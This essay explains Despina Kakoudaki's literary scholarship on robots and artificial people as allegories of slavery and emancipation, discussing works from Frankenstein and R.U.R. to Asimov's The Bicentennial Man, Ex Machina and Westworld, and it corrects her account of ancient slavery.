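# Despina Kakoudaki on robots as slaves and the story of robot rebellion

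## Who is Despina Kakoudaki, and how does she study stories about robots?

Despina Kakoudaki is a scholar of literature and film at American University in Washington, D.C., who writes about robots, androids and other made people in fiction. Her main work on the subject, *Anatomy of a Robot* (2014), follows these figures from ancient myth to recent cinema. She argues that they stand for people whom real societies enslaved or denied rights, and that the familiar plot in which robots rise against their makers recalls slavery and the struggles for freedom from it and from other legal conditions that deny people rights.

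Kakoudaki earned her first degree in Athens in 1991 and her doctorate in comparative literature at Berkeley in 2000. She taught at Harvard until 2007, when she moved to American University. Her CV of June 2020 lists publications on disaster films, melodrama, Hitchcock, wartime pin-ups and the Spanish director Pedro Almodóvar as well as robots, so she comes to robots as someone who interprets plots and images.

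Kakoudaki was connecting robots with slavery well before the book. She lectured on race, robots and civil rights at Amherst College in 2006, and in 2011 gave a conference paper called "Robots and Slaves: History, Allegory and the Structural Logic of the Robot Story". In May 2014 she gave a talk with the same title at the Center for Cultural Studies at UC Santa Cruz, whose notice described the book as forthcoming. An allegory is a story whose characters and events stand for something else. In Kakoudaki's reading, a robot that wins or loses its freedom stands for people who gain or lose rights.

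Her essay *Unmaking People* appeared in *Science Fiction Studies* in 2018 for the bicentenary of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. It discusses the novel alongside the film *Ex Machina* and pairs objects coming to life with the reverse process, which she calls de-animation, where people treat a person as a thing. That October she gave a plenary lecture on robots and the legacies of slavery at the University of Alabama, the last talk on robots listed in her CV. By 2019 she was lecturing on genetics and medical ethics and had published an article on *Game of Thrones*.

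Kakoudaki appears to have published nothing on AI since 2022, so her known writing on robots predates ChatGPT. Web and news searches found no article or talk, though they could have missed one. American University's page on her lists courses for 2024–25 but no publication or lecture after 2018. She still directs the university's Humanities Lab, according to the literature department's faculty list.

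### The artificial person

Kakoudaki's basic term is the artificial person, an imaginary humanlike being that is made rather than born. The term covers robots, androids, cyborgs (part flesh, part machine), clockwork automata, Frankenstein's creature and the golem, a figure in Jewish legend whom a rabbi brings to life by ritual. She calls the tradition of such stories and images, with its recurring plots and conventions, the discourse of the artificial person. In *Anatomy of a Robot*, she covers material from Aristotle's *Physics* and the alchemists to *Metropolis*, *The Twilight Zone*, the fiction of Philip K. Dick and Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*.

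Kakoudaki groups figures as different as a clay giant, a metal butler and a corpse stitched together in a workshop because she thinks what matters is what happens to them in the story. A historian of technology would have little reason to put them in one book, since they have no materials in common. Kakoudaki organises the book around four things that keep happening to them, with a chapter on each.

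The artificial birth comes first, and its core is the animating scene, the moment in a story when lifeless matter comes to life. In Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the scene takes a few lines, in which rain hits the window, a candle has nearly burned out, and the creature opens a yellow eye and convulses. Kakoudaki points out that the creature arrives as an adult, without sex, a mother or a childhood, and that everything pregnancy hides inside a body happens on a table where a spectator can watch it. She adds in *Unmaking People* that the scene also resembles a deathbed in reverse, because the artificial body starts out inert and gains awareness, movement and an identity, whereas a dying body loses its faculties one by one and falls still.

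Robots in fiction offer a fantasy of a body under control. They seldom bleed, smell or leak, their parts can be replaced, and they may feel no emotion and fear no death. In July 2014, on the Washington radio programme *The Kojo Nnamdi Show*, Kakoudaki contrasted this body with the zombie's, which is all exposed flesh and appetite. In *We, Robot*, an American University article on the book, she also contrasts Iron Man, a man inside a machine, with the Terminator, a machine inside what looks like a man.

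The mechanical slave is a robot made to serve as a worker, soldier, servant or perfect wife. This element depends on the artificial birth, because a being who arrives fully grown can start work at once. Kakoudaki notes that such a being also misses the protection that a society owes to children.

Stories about the existential cyborg use an artificial person to explore what a self is. A typical example is a character who believes she is human and learns that she is not, like Rachael in *Blade Runner*, whose memories belong to someone else. Kakoudaki sees a fixed pattern in these discoveries. The character moves from "I thought I was A" to "now I know I am B", and B is always the more self-aware position, so learning that she is artificial becomes a kind of awakening.

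### Three premises

Three assumptions underlie the four elements, and Kakoudaki sets them out in the book's introduction. The first is that the tradition is older than modern technology. The second is that its stereotypes are what needs explaining. The third is that its power comes from its figures being unreal, so it doesn't depend on real robots arriving soon.

The claim about age is the easiest to check. In the Greek myth of Pandora, the gods make a woman and add her qualities one at a time, beauty first and then the craft of weaving. In other ancient stories, people grow from a dragon's sown teeth, or golden maidens are hammered out of metal. Kakoudaki observes that the maker uses the arts of the time, whether farming, metalwork or textiles. Later stories use electricity and computing. She argues that the animating scene survives each change of technique because it gives an invisible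 force something to act on. Nobody can depict a soul directly, only its effect on a body that lay inert a moment ago, and writers around 1800 had the same difficulty with electricity.

Kakoudaki's comparison does not depend on Shelley having copied the story of Pandora or the golem. She sets aside questions of influence and asks what readers can learn from the recurrence itself, so she does not have to document a chain of borrowing across more than two thousand years. But the likeness between a myth and a film then rests on her description of both, which another reader could dispute case by case. She also keeps the differences between the stories in view. Popular culture tends to turn the maker of the golem into an early scientist, and she objects that in the legends the power to give life remains God's throughout.

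Kakoudaki treats stereotypes as evidence, though critics usually see a cliché as a failure of imagination. If stories about the future keep repeating the same few scenes, something other than the future must explain the repetition. Her discussion of clones on *The Kojo Nnamdi Show* gives an example. A real clone would begin as a cell, then gestate, be born and grow up, yet the film *The Island* shows rows of adult bodies waiting for surgeons to harvest their organs. The biology was well known when the film came out, so ignorance is a poor explanation. Her explanation is that audiences have learned over centuries to recognise an artificial person by its adult birth, and find it hard to think of anything that grows as artificial. Artificial children, such as the robot boy in Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, are therefore rare.

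Kakoudaki examines the best-known stereotype, the scientist who wants to play God, by comparing editions of *Frankenstein*. The 1818 edition presents Victor Frankenstein's research as unconventional but rational and never explains why he flees from his creature. In 1831, Shelley gave Victor speeches of remorse and added a preface in which she says that any human attempt to mock the Creator's work must be frightful. Kakoudaki argues that the moral most people now attach to the novel comes largely from this revision. She then turns to Victor's unexplained rejection of his creature, which the moral covers up.

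Kakoudaki holds that an object can come to life only in fiction. Writers and film-makers are therefore free to shape the scene around whatever troubles them, and advances in engineering can't confirm or refute what they imagine. She applies this even to stories with plausible technology. In the 2014 interview, she said that the computers in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Her* were realistic enough when they helped to run a spaceship or sorted a man's email. The films exaggerated by turning them into characters, largely through voices that are gendered, full of feeling and suggestive of a body that neither machine has. Her observation about how the films build a character out of a voice still holds, although the example has dated now that commercial assistants have expressive voices of their own.

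### From *R.U.R.* to ASIMO

In her introduction, Kakoudaki tests these premises on a history of robots found in many popular accounts, in which people first imagine a robot, then build a crude one, then build a good one. The history begins with *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot". It continues with Elektro, a seven-foot metal man that Westinghouse showed at the 1939 New York World's Fair, where it walked, smoked cigarettes and talked using a record player. It ends with ASIMO, the walking humanoid that Honda unveiled in 2000.

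She finds this line satisfying and misleading. It is satisfying because the play seems to have predicted the later machines, and their existence makes the play seem more substantial. It is misleading because it treats fiction as an early stage of engineering. The makers of Čapek's robots grow them from an artificial living substance, so they are not even mechanical. They also suffer, think and revolt, and neither Elektro nor ASIMO brought anyone closer to making such a being. Someone who reads the play as a forecast will ask how close engineers have come to fulfilling it, and will probably not ask why Čapek's audience in 1921 cared about manufactured workers.

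On Kakoudaki's premises, *R.U.R.* is more closely related to *Frankenstein* and the golem legends than to the robots from Honda's laboratory. Elektro would still have a place in the story, as a performance in which a metal man obeys orders in front of a crowd that already knows from plays and films what a robot is supposed to do. The fiction influences the exhibit. The weak point of this view is that some engineers did grow up on robot stories and set out to build what they had read about, so the popular line describes a real chain of inspiration. But it cannot explain why the stories gripped people before any such machine existed.

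### Haraway, Hayles and the older human question

Two theorists had already made such figures a subject for the humanities, and Kakoudaki takes a different approach from both. In "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985), the historian of science Donna Haraway used the cyborg, a hybrid of organism and machine, to describe how people already live, entangled with their technologies and without any myth of a pure origin. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary critic N. Katherine Hayles described how scientists after the Second World War came to think of information as separable from bodies. A new idea of the person, the posthuman, grew out of this, and Hayles distrusted any version of it that leaves out the body.

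Haraway's cyborg has no origin story in the usual Western sense, but an origin story is almost essential to Kakoudaki's artificial person, because her analysis starts with the scene of its making. Haraway hoped that the cyborg would loosen the boundary between human and machine, whereas the robots of popular fiction are, in Kakoudaki's words, often "policing the limits of the human". A reader familiar with Haraway's essay may expect a film android to rebel against old categories, but find a very traditional character with an exaggerated male or female body and a longing to be accepted.

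Kakoudaki is closer to Hayles, because both insist on embodiment. They differ mostly in time scale. The posthuman refers to a change in thinking in the second half of the twentieth century, while the patterns Kakoudaki studies go back to antiquity and keep leading back to the question of what constitutes the human. American University reports that she warns against reading any robot story solely as a product of its period. Haraway and Hayles are more useful for understanding what computers do to real people, since Kakoudaki studies imaginary beings and what people have used them to think about.

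### Models of the human

This is also why Kakoudaki avoids calling artificial people imitations. The word implies an original and a copy, which easily suggests that the copy wants to replace the original. A critic who starts with that vocabulary has already accepted the plot of the robot war before examining any stories. Kakoudaki prefers to speak of analogies, symbolic experiments and "a type of modeling". A model in this sense puts a difficult question in a simpler setting, where writers can explore it through a story.

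Her example is the sense of humour. It is easy to tell a robot that it is not human because it cannot take a joke, but much harder to tell a person that she is human because she can, since being human plainly involves more than that. With a robot, a writer can test one criterion for being human at a time. These criteria also change. Enlightenment philosophers defined humans by their reason, because animals were alive too but did not seem to reason. Twentieth-century fiction then produced robots that had only reason, and reason was no longer enough; feeling, intuition and the body took its place. Kakoudaki's reversal would be hard to explain if robots were only copies of people, because the idea of the human that they supposedly copy keeps changing.

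A model can also show something about the real people in the story. In *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, a couple whose son is in a coma adopt a robot boy, then abandon him in a forest after their son recovers. Kakoudaki notices that the parents had been ready to overlook the difference between the two children, even though the film seems at first to be about that difference. They needed a child, and either kind would do. Their treatment of the artificial boy shows how little security the real one had.

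## Why are robots in fiction so often slaves?

In *Unmaking People*, Kakoudaki argues that artificial people are cast as slaves because they are born as adults, ready to work at once and without a child's protections. Human parents feed and teach a child for years before it can earn anything, but the maker of an artificial person skips those years.

Makers in fiction usually give a robot an exaggerated male or female body, and the robot then does the jobs that society traditionally assigns to men or women, depending on that body.

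An artificial person also has no family, which brings it close to what historians mean by a slave. *What Is Slavery?*, a chapter on the ancient world, gives the two definitions that modern scholars mostly use. One treats slaves as human property, and the other treats slavery as social death, the violent domination of dishonoured outsiders whose ties of kinship nobody acknowledges. Real slaveholders imposed this condition by selling people away from their relatives and giving them new names, but a fictional inventor doesn't need to, because a robot has no relatives to begin with. Kakoudaki herself uses the term social death for the isolation of Frankenstein's creature.

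### Objects into people, people into objects

Kakoudaki compares the scene in which a robot comes to life to a law that frees slaves. The scene begins with an object on a table and ends with someone who can look back at the maker and want something. The law similarly turns property into a person with rights. Kakoudaki argues that this likeness lets a writer show the granting of rights, which is hard to picture, as something that happens to a body.

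Although nobody has ever brought a statue to life, owners and governments have done the reverse, turning people into objects by law and on an enormous scale. Kakoudaki points out that Enlightenment thinkers were defining the person as a bearer of rights while Europeans were running a worldwide slave trade. If rights make someone a person, taking them away can unmake that person. She concludes that "stories of making people include the memory of unmaking them."

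Kakoudaki claims that a plot in which an object wins its freedom makes sense to audiences because they already know of people who were treated as objects. She does not mean that every writer or viewer is thinking about slavery, and she allows that the memory of it may be implicit or disowned. This makes the claim hard to test, because a story that never mentions slavery can count as evidence along with one that does.

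In SFcrowsnest's *Anatomy Of A Robot by Despina Kakoudaki (book review)* (2014), Geoff Willmetts reports that Kakoudaki likens the robots in most of Isaac Asimov's stories to Black labour. He had never read the stories that way, since none of those robots complained about its rights. But a robot designed to obey would not complain. In "Runaround" (1942), one of Asimov's characters says that manufacturers built "slave complexes" into the early talking robots, so Asimov had the comparison in mind long before civil rights became a common theme in science fiction. Willmetts also notes that Kakoudaki's chapter on robot rights concentrates on an Asimov story whose robot does ask for his freedom, which is much better evidence for her comparison.

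### Andrew Martin's two hundred years

Asimov's *The Bicentennial Man* (1976) follows a household robot named Andrew from his delivery to the Martin family until his death two centuries later as a legal human being. Like all of Asimov's robots, he has three laws built into his brain. He may not harm a human or let one come to harm, he must obey humans unless that would cause harm, and he must protect himself unless that conflicts with the other two.

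Andrew has a gift for carving wood. Gerald Martin, his owner, sells the work and puts half the money into an account in Andrew's name. Decades later, Andrew offers Martin nearly $600,000 for his freedom, and Martin angrily walks out of the room. In *The Semisesquicentennial Man*, a look back at the story, Liptak asks how even well-meaning people come to obstruct someone else's freedom. Martin, for example, has treated Andrew generously for years but takes the request as an insult.

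The case goes to court, where the opposing attorney argues that only a human being can be free. The judge asks Andrew what he would gain from freedom, given how well he lives. Andrew asks whether the judge would wish to be a slave. The judge rules that nobody may deny freedom to an object with a mind advanced enough to understand and want it.

On The Kojo Nnamdi Show, Kakoudaki said that Asimov wrote the story more or less to mark the 200th anniversary of the United States, and that Andrew embodies a promise of emancipation as old as the country. She finds the story bittersweet because Americans in 1976 were celebrating their achievements while civil rights remained contested. She hears echoes of civil rights history in how Andrew gains rights one at a time through the courts, including the rights to hold money, wear clothes and alter his own body.

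Asimov's plot is less orderly than this summary. Martin's lawyer advises him to put Andrew's money in a trust and wait for someone to object. Andrew starts wearing trousers without asking a court. He gets a new body because his lawyer threatens to sue the manufacturer, U.S. Robots. His freedom is the only right he wins by a court ruling, and it does not keep him safe. Two young men stop him on his way to the library, order him to undress and discuss making him take himself apart. One of them reasons that a robot who belongs to nobody might as well belong to them. Andrew's built-in laws still compel him to obey any stranger.

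The attack strengthens Kakoudaki's comparison. Free Black Americans before the Civil War faced a similar danger from kidnappers, who sold them into slavery even if they had papers showing they were free. In the story, the Martins respond with a public campaign, and the legislature eventually forbids orders that harm robots. The penalties are weak, and Andrew's lawyer later admits that the law is mostly unenforceable.

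### Why the law is not enough

Kakoudaki's reading of the story depends as much on Andrew's body as on his lawsuits. In the 2014 interview, she argued that legal emancipation never fully separates from an older, intuitive way of recognising a human being by the body. Andrew's experience supports this. While he is made of metal, the people who commission his work stare at him for wearing clothes, despite his court ruling. Once he has synthetic skin, he can sit in a library for hours undisturbed.

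He then designs a chamber that draws energy from food, and later artificial organs, which doctors also fit to ageing humans. Since humans now share these parts, his law firm brings a suit claiming that a man with a mechanical heart is no longer human, and deliberately loses it in a way that produces a broad ruling. The World Court holds that no number of artificial parts can take away a person's humanity.

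The ruling does not help Andrew, because the court requires a human to have an organic brain and his is an alloy of platinum and iridium. He suggests defining a brain by what it can do. Chee Li-hsing, his ally in the World Legislature, replies that his opponents will always object that somebody built his brain, whereas theirs grew. A human can therefore replace almost every organ and still count as human, but a robot with the same organs cannot.

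Andrew decides that his immortality is the real reason people cannot accept him as human. He has a surgeon alter his brain so that it will run down in about a year. The legislature then relents, and the World President declares him a man on the 200th anniversary of his construction. In Kakoudaki's account, he meets a legal standard and a bodily one at the same time, on his deathbed.

### *Frankenstein* and *The Stepford Wives*

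Andrew takes two centuries to go from object to person, while Frankenstein's creature does so in a few lines and loses that status almost at once. In *Anatomy of a Robot*, Kakoudaki notices that Victor Frankenstein calls the creature "it" as it comes to life and "he" by the next paragraph. Victor then recoils and runs away. Kakoudaki treats his flight as the second half of the animating scene, in which Victor socially unmakes the person his science has just made.

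How political the novel is depends on why Victor runs. If he rejects the creature for being artificial, readers who accept his reason also accept that a being's origin can justify shutting it out. Racial theories use the same reasoning when they claim that some people are unfit for rights by nature. Kakoudaki argues that the 1818 text supplies no such justification. Her best evidence is that the creature complains of loneliness and abuse but never suggests that his construction disqualifies him from human company. "Misery made me a fiend," he tells Victor. Victor is the one who thinks in terms of breeding and imagines the creature's children as "a race of devils".

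Kakoudaki compares *Frankenstein* with *Caleb Williams* (1794) by Mary Shelley's father, William Godwin, in which a powerful man hunts a servant across England to protect his reputation. Godwin shows whose interests the injustice serves and how social rank makes it possible, but Shelley doesn't explain the creature's treatment in this way. It therefore looks arbitrary, and Kakoudaki thinks this makes it disturbing.

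This reading supports her claims about exclusion better than her claims about slavery. Nobody owns the creature or sets him to work, and in a late quarrel he is the one who calls Victor "slave." *Frankenstein* shows how someone can be alive and still not count as a person, but other stories have to provide the link with forced labour.

Kakoudaki's example of de-animation is *The Stepford Wives* (1975), directed by Bryan Forbes. The men of a prosperous suburb replace their wives with mechanical copies that cook, clean and agree with them, so women who begin with opinions and legal rights end as household equipment. The film also shows why she does not confine her argument to race, since the husbands want the services of a wife without having to deal with a person.

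### Ancient and modern slavery

On The Kojo Nnamdi Show, Kakoudaki distinguished ancient slavery from the slavery of the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries. In the ancient world, she said, people became slaves through circumstance, by being captured in war or falling into debt, and could become free again. She said the later slavery was more hereditary, and that it was racist in that it targeted particular populations.

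Part of this contrast has good support. *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire* describes Roman slavery as very different from slavery in the Americas, because Roman owners often freed their slaves and the prospect of freedom gave slaves a reason to cooperate. The Romans also took slaves from every region they could reach and did not limit slavery to one race.

Kakoudaki's contrast is wrong about heredity. Under Roman law, the child of an enslaved mother was a slave, whoever the father was. Historians disagree about how many slaves were acquired this way. Harris (1999) considered abandoned infants an important source and suspected that the surviving evidence understates imports from beyond the frontiers. He also noted that Walter Scheidel had revived the argument that the slave population reproduced itself. On either view, many Roman slaves had never fought in a war or been in debt.

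Greece had hereditary servitude too. *What Is Slavery?* discusses the helots of Sparta and the *woikeis* of Crete, native people who lived in families and gave their masters part of their harvest. Lewis finds in *Slavery and Manumission* that Greek communities began to regulate slavery by law very early, so it was a settled institution as well as a misfortune of war. "Reversible" is also too generous as a general description, because most Roman slaves died in slavery and those who were freed still owed obedience to their former owners.

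These corrections do little to weaken her account of robots. A robot's makers intend it for service before it exists, so its position is closer to racial slavery in the Americas than to the enslavement of a prisoner of war or a debtor. In the Americas, a mother's status determined her baby's future, and slaveholders claimed that nature had fitted some peoples for the work.

Andrew's story has elements of both systems. He offers to buy his freedom, keeps his owners' surname and stays close to their household, as many freed slaves in Rome did. But the last obstacle is his origin, which no payment or achievement can change.

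### The slave who cannot be emancipated

In the same interview, Kakoudaki suggested that the ideal robot servant reflects "the desire for a slave that will be un-emancipatable". Because slaves were people, they ran away, rebelled or saved up to buy their freedom, and owners needed constant force to hold on to them. A robot programmed to enjoy serving would have no wish for another life, so nobody could emancipate it in any meaningful way.

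Asimov develops this idea in detail, although Kakoudaki does not cite him for it. The surgeon who performs Andrew's last operation is also a robot. When Andrew asks whether he would like to be a man, the surgeon says that he would rather be a better surgeon and that he takes pleasure in obeying.

U.S. Robots responds to Andrew's artistic talent by designing robots with narrower minds. After he obtains a new body, the company builds central computers that control brainless robots from a distance, so that the robots cannot want anything and the computers have no bodies to change. The judge had granted Andrew his freedom because he wished for it, and the company makes sure that its later products can never qualify for freedom in the same way.

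A more innocent explanation for the robot servant is that people want their housework done without wronging anyone. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. But a loom can do its work without resembling a person, and storytellers keep giving the machine a face, good manners and a place in the household, as if part of the attraction were having a person at one's command. Some of this may be because a story needs characters. Kakoudaki's remark is a plausible explanation for the rest, though she offered it tentatively and in passing.

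### Does Andrew have to earn his humanity?

The weak point of the allegory is that robots, unlike human beings, are built to serve. If a robot stands for an enslaved person, a reader might conclude that the enslaved person was also meant to serve, as defenders of slavery claimed. Kakoudaki raised this problem herself in the interview, where she said that the robot freedom story echoes emancipation "with certain problems" and named the fact that a robot is a programmable slave from the start. She in effect limits the comparison, since the way others treat a robot can resemble slavery even though its origin does not.

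A second difficulty, harder to answer, is how much Andrew must do to be recognised as human. Gerald Martin's daughter tells the court that he has served the family faithfully and made it a great deal of money. Li-hsing later says that everyone would admit he has "earned the prize of humanity". By then he has been an artist, a historian and the founder of a branch of medicine, but he still has to die before the legislature will act.

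Blum (2016), in *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition*, a study of Asimov's robot stories, starts from the idea that slavery denies slaves their humanity and asks what exactly it denies them. Enslaved people were always human, so emancipation gave back something that others had withheld. But the World Legislature rewards Asimov's robot Andrew with a status he has never had. Tassanyi (2025), in the Czech dissertation *Robot jako cizinec* ("Robot as a Stranger"), similarly concludes that Andrew is recognized as an equal only if he takes on human traits.

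His success also does little for anyone else. He assures Li-hsing that he would set no precedent, because he is the only free robot and there will never be another. He gets the operation that wins him his humanity by giving the robot surgeon a direct order, which the surgeon must obey under its built-in laws.

Kakoudaki could draw an answer from *Unmaking People*, where she argues that the line between human and non-human is political and that Frankenstein's creature is right to call his exclusion unfair. On that view, the legislators who keep setting Andrew new tests are at fault. Some of Asimov's text supports this. The judge asks only whether Andrew understands freedom and wants it, and Li-hsing says her colleagues are hiding an emotional dislike behind their arguments.

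In the interview, however, Kakoudaki describes Andrew's death as the final gesture that makes him both human and a citizen, and she does not object that he had to die for this. Asimov's ending contains no objection either. At the ceremony, the World President shakes Andrew's hand before a worldwide audience, and nobody suggests that the legislature should have acted before he was dying.

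## Why do the robots rebel?

Andrew Martin pursues his freedom through lawyers and never harms anyone, whereas the Robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* kill almost the entire human race. The play opened in Prague early in 1921 and reached New York in 1922, according to Seton Hill University's online guide, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. An English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair followed in 1923.

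### The factory and the revolt

Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923) begins in the office of a factory on a remote island, where the general manager, Harry Domin, is dictating letters about orders for thousands of Robots. He explains the business to a visitor, Helena Glory. A scientist named Rossum discovered a substance that behaved like living matter but had a different chemistry. He wanted to prove that God was unnecessary, and he spent ten years on an artificial man that lived for three days. A younger Rossum, an engineer, saw that artificial people could be a product. He designed a worker that couldn't feel happy or play the piano, because those abilities don't help with weaving or counting.

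The factory makes a thousand Robots from one batch of paste and weaves their nerves and veins in a spinning mill. A Robot costs $150, lasts twenty years at best and replaces two and a half workmen. The chief engineer calls human childhood "a sheer absurdity" because it wastes so much time, and Kakoudaki also identifies skipping childhood as an advantage of artificial birth. Domin expects Robots to make goods almost free and to end "the servitude of man to man", but he does not count the Robots' own work as servitude.

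Helena represents the Humanity League, whose 200,000 members want to liberate the Robots. She mistakes Domin's typist, a Robot named Sulla, for a woman, then mistakes the human managers for Robots and offers them the League's help. The managers find her cause funny. One of them asks what a Robot would buy with wages, since nothing pleases it. When Domin threatens to have Sulla cut open to prove that she is a Robot, Sulla doesn't object. At this point the Robots closely resemble the slave Kakoudaki describes, whom nobody could emancipate.

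Ten years later, Helena is Domin's wife. She wants the Robots to be more human, so Dr Gall, the company's physiologist, has secretly changed the formula for a few hundred of them. These Robots lead a world revolt, which succeeds easily because Robots far outnumber people and already serve as soldiers. They spare only Alquist, the company's builder, because he is a worker. But the formula is lost and Alquist cannot reconstruct it, so the Robots will wear out with nobody to replace them. In the epilogue, he discovers two young Robots, one male and one female, who resemble Adam and Eve, and the play ends with the prospect that humanity will begin again.

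In Čapek's plot, ill-treatment alone does not cause the revolt. The early Robots are treated no better than the later ones, but they are unable to mind it. Later Robots can mind because a reformer sympathizes with them, although the company was already moving in the same direction for its own reasons. In the first act, Gall is developing nerves that feel pain so that Robots will stop damaging themselves at work, and he admits that they will be less happy.

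### Workers or slaves?

In the introduction to *Anatomy of a Robot*, Kakoudaki reads Čapek's Robots as the industrial working class and their revolt as a thinly veiled proletarian revolution. Čapek was writing three years after the Russian Revolution, which fits this reading, as does the Robots' decision to spare Alquist. But she also says the word "robot" ties these figures to servitude, enslavement and revolt.

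Čapek's brother Josef suggested the word "robot", according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots*. It comes from the Czech *robota*, which the encyclopedia translates as "statute labour" and Hornyak, in the *Literary Review*, as "forced labour". *Robota* was the unpaid work that peasants in the Czech lands owed their lords until 1848. A peasant who owed it had a household and usually some land, but could not refuse the work. This differed from both factory employment and American slavery, so the word is compatible with both of Kakoudaki's readings.

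Kakoudaki's introduction places the class and slavery readings side by side. It does not explain how a play about class could begin the line of later robot stories that she connects with racial slavery. Those stories depend on ownership, whereas nobody owns a factory worker, who can resign. She discusses robots and the history of enslavement in a later chapter, "The Mechanical Slave".

Some of the connection between robots and slaves is already in Čapek's play. When Helena says that her town council "engaged" some Robots as street-sweepers, Domin corrects her: "Robots are bought and sold." He also refuses responsibility for Robots that spoiled at sea, treating them as perishable cargo. He named two of his Robots Marius and Sulla, after the Roman generals. Slaveholders in the Americas also gave the people they enslaved classical names, such as Caesar and Pompey. The company has sent half a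 million "tropical Robots" to grow corn in Argentina.

Now and then a Robot throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robot's Cramp", blame a fault in the mechanism, and send the Robot to the stamping mill. Helena thinks it may be a sort of revolt. In 1851, the American physician Samuel Cartwright similarly invented a disease, drapetomania, to explain why slaves ran away.

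Čapek criticises the treatment of workers by imagining them as property. Even a spectator who misses the criticism of factories sees property rising against its owners. When the play opened in New York, slavery had ended in the United States less than sixty years before, so Americans had good reason to think of slaves where a Prague audience might have thought of strikers. This is an inference about audiences, but Kakoudaki's argument depends on something like it.

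Čapek may not have seen much of a gap. In the University of Oxford's *Reimagined Czech classic launches Schwarzman Theatre* (2026), Rajendra Chitnis, who teaches Czech literature there, describes Čapek's subject as the human capacity to dehumanise others in order to exploit them, whether they are factory workers, colonial subjects or slaves. Replying to critics after a public discussion of the play in London, Čapek wrote that he "was much more interested in men than in Robots".

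### Why the uprising lasted

On The Kojo Nnamdi Show, Kakoudaki gave two reasons why the uprising plot remained popular in the twentieth century. A robot slave that turns on its masters recalls the traumas of historical slavery and their effects on present societies, so the suggestion of a racial uprising gave the story much of its force. The Cold War then kept the story popular by supplying another conflict between "us" and "them".

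Kakoudaki did not explain in the interview how the Cold War influenced the story, but *Unmaking People* may help explain it. The paper describes a paranoid strain in late twentieth-century fiction, in which finding out who and what someone is becomes an urgent matter of national security. A robot that passes for human fits easily into such a story because it can act as a spy.

*The Terminator* (1984) fits Kakoudaki's explanation well: an American defence computer starts a nuclear war and later sends a killer disguised as a man. But *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humans captive, came out in 1999, eight years after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Asimov kept writing about obedient robots through some of the tensest years of the Cold War. Neither case refutes Kakoudaki, who claims only that the Cold War prolonged the rebellion plot. They do suggest that the Cold War mattered less to robot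 stories than the older fear of a servant's revenge.

### Humans and robots on the same side

In the same interview, Kakoudaki said that stories of all humans at war with all robots were losing popularity. In newer stories, some humans and robots joined forces against other humans and robots. She added that the old opposition was still strong and sometimes moved into another part of the story.

Her first example was *Battlestar Galactica* (2003–2009), in which humans fight the Cylons, a race of artificial people. A pilot, Sharon Valerii, discovers that she is a Cylon when she sabotages her ship and shoots her commander. Eventually a group of Cylons breaks with the others and allies with the humans, and some of the humans mutiny rather than accept the alliance. Kakoudaki noted that such coalitions rest on a common goal or an idea of a shared future.

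A comparison with the original 1978 series partly supports Kakoudaki. There the Cylons are just the enemy, as one would expect from a Cold War story. But an alien race built those Cylons, and only in the later series are they servants whom humans made and who rebelled. The memory of slavery became more prominent just as the two sides became harder to tell apart. One of Kakoudaki's two explanations for the uprising plot can therefore become less relevant without weakening the other.

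Her second example was *Elysium* (2013), where the rich live on a space station with machines that cure any illness, while the poor live on a ruined Earth. Robots police the poor, but they have no cause of their own. Kakoudaki called them bystanders who would help clean up the planet if ordered to, which leaves the question of whether people intend to help one another. At the end, a change to the station's computer system makes every human on Earth a citizen, and robots set off with medical supplies.

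### Ava and Kyoko

*Ex Machina* (2014), directed by Alex Garland, has only a handful of characters and no war. Nathan, the head of a technology company, invites a programmer named Caleb to his isolated house to judge whether Ava, an artificial woman, has a mind. The test is a loose version of Alan Turing's, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Ava flirts with Caleb, persuades him to help her and escapes, leaving Nathan dead and Caleb locked in the house.

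Kakoudaki is at least as interested in Kyoko, Nathan's silent assistant, who cooks, cleans, dances and sleeps with him. Caleb assumes from the start that she is human, and Kakoudaki thinks the audience does too, partly because of stereotypes of young Asian women as servants and sexual objects. Kyoko has therefore passed a harder test than Turing's, without speaking and without anyone noticing. When she peels back her skin to reveal machinery, viewers have to demote someone they had accepted as a person.

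The plot develops Ava from an object into a person and turns Kyoko from a person into an object, so the film contains the whole cycle of animation and de-animation. Kakoudaki argues that Ava is the one giving a performance. Nathan could cover her machinery with skin and clothes, but then Caleb would have nothing to test. Nathan's cruelty to Kyoko looks the same before and after the audience learns that she is a machine, so it doesn't depend on her being one.

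Some critics accused the film of objectifying its female characters. Kakoudaki replies that they sometimes confused Ava and Kyoko being manufactured objects with men treating them as objects because they are women. The distinction is useful because, for most of the film, Nathan can ignore Kyoko the way a powerful man ignores a human servant. Her argument is weaker for viewers who guess early on that Kyoko is artificial, which is easy to do because Nathan builds artificial women.

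Before leaving, Ava opens a closet of Nathan's earlier models, damaged women of various races. She takes skin, hair and an arm from them, most of the skin from an Asian body, and walks out as a white woman in a white dress and high heels. She does nothing for the women she leaves behind. Kakoudaki sees a lack of solidarity in this, and says Ava makes herself an identity "out of the detritus of what patriarchy has done to women".

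Ava's escape is therefore a slave's flight rather than a rebellion. She has no cause beyond her own freedom, whereas Čapek's few hundred altered Robots incite the rest to revolt and spare Alquist because he works as they do. She resembles Andrew Martin, whose victory also helped no other robot. The film fits Kakoudaki's account of the decline of the robot war, since a human and a robot work together. But for Ava the partnership is only a means of escape, and it ends as soon as the door opens.

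### After 2014

*Westworld* (2016–2022) begins in a theme park where visitors may do as they like to artificial people called hosts. While the series was still running, Kakoudaki described the hosts as "real people, coerced and traumatized into submission". They rise against the humans at the end of the first season, as Čapek's Robots do. In the third season, their leader joins a human veteran against a man whose computer directs other people's lives, the kind of alliance Kakoudaki described. By the fourth, the series has returned to war between humans and robots, with the roles reversed. Hosts rule humans and use them for entertainment, though a few hosts take the humans' side.

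*The Creator* (2023) fits Kakoudaki's account much better. In the film, the United States is trying to exterminate robots after a nuclear explosion in Los Angeles, while people in Asia live alongside them. An American soldier changes sides to protect a robot child.

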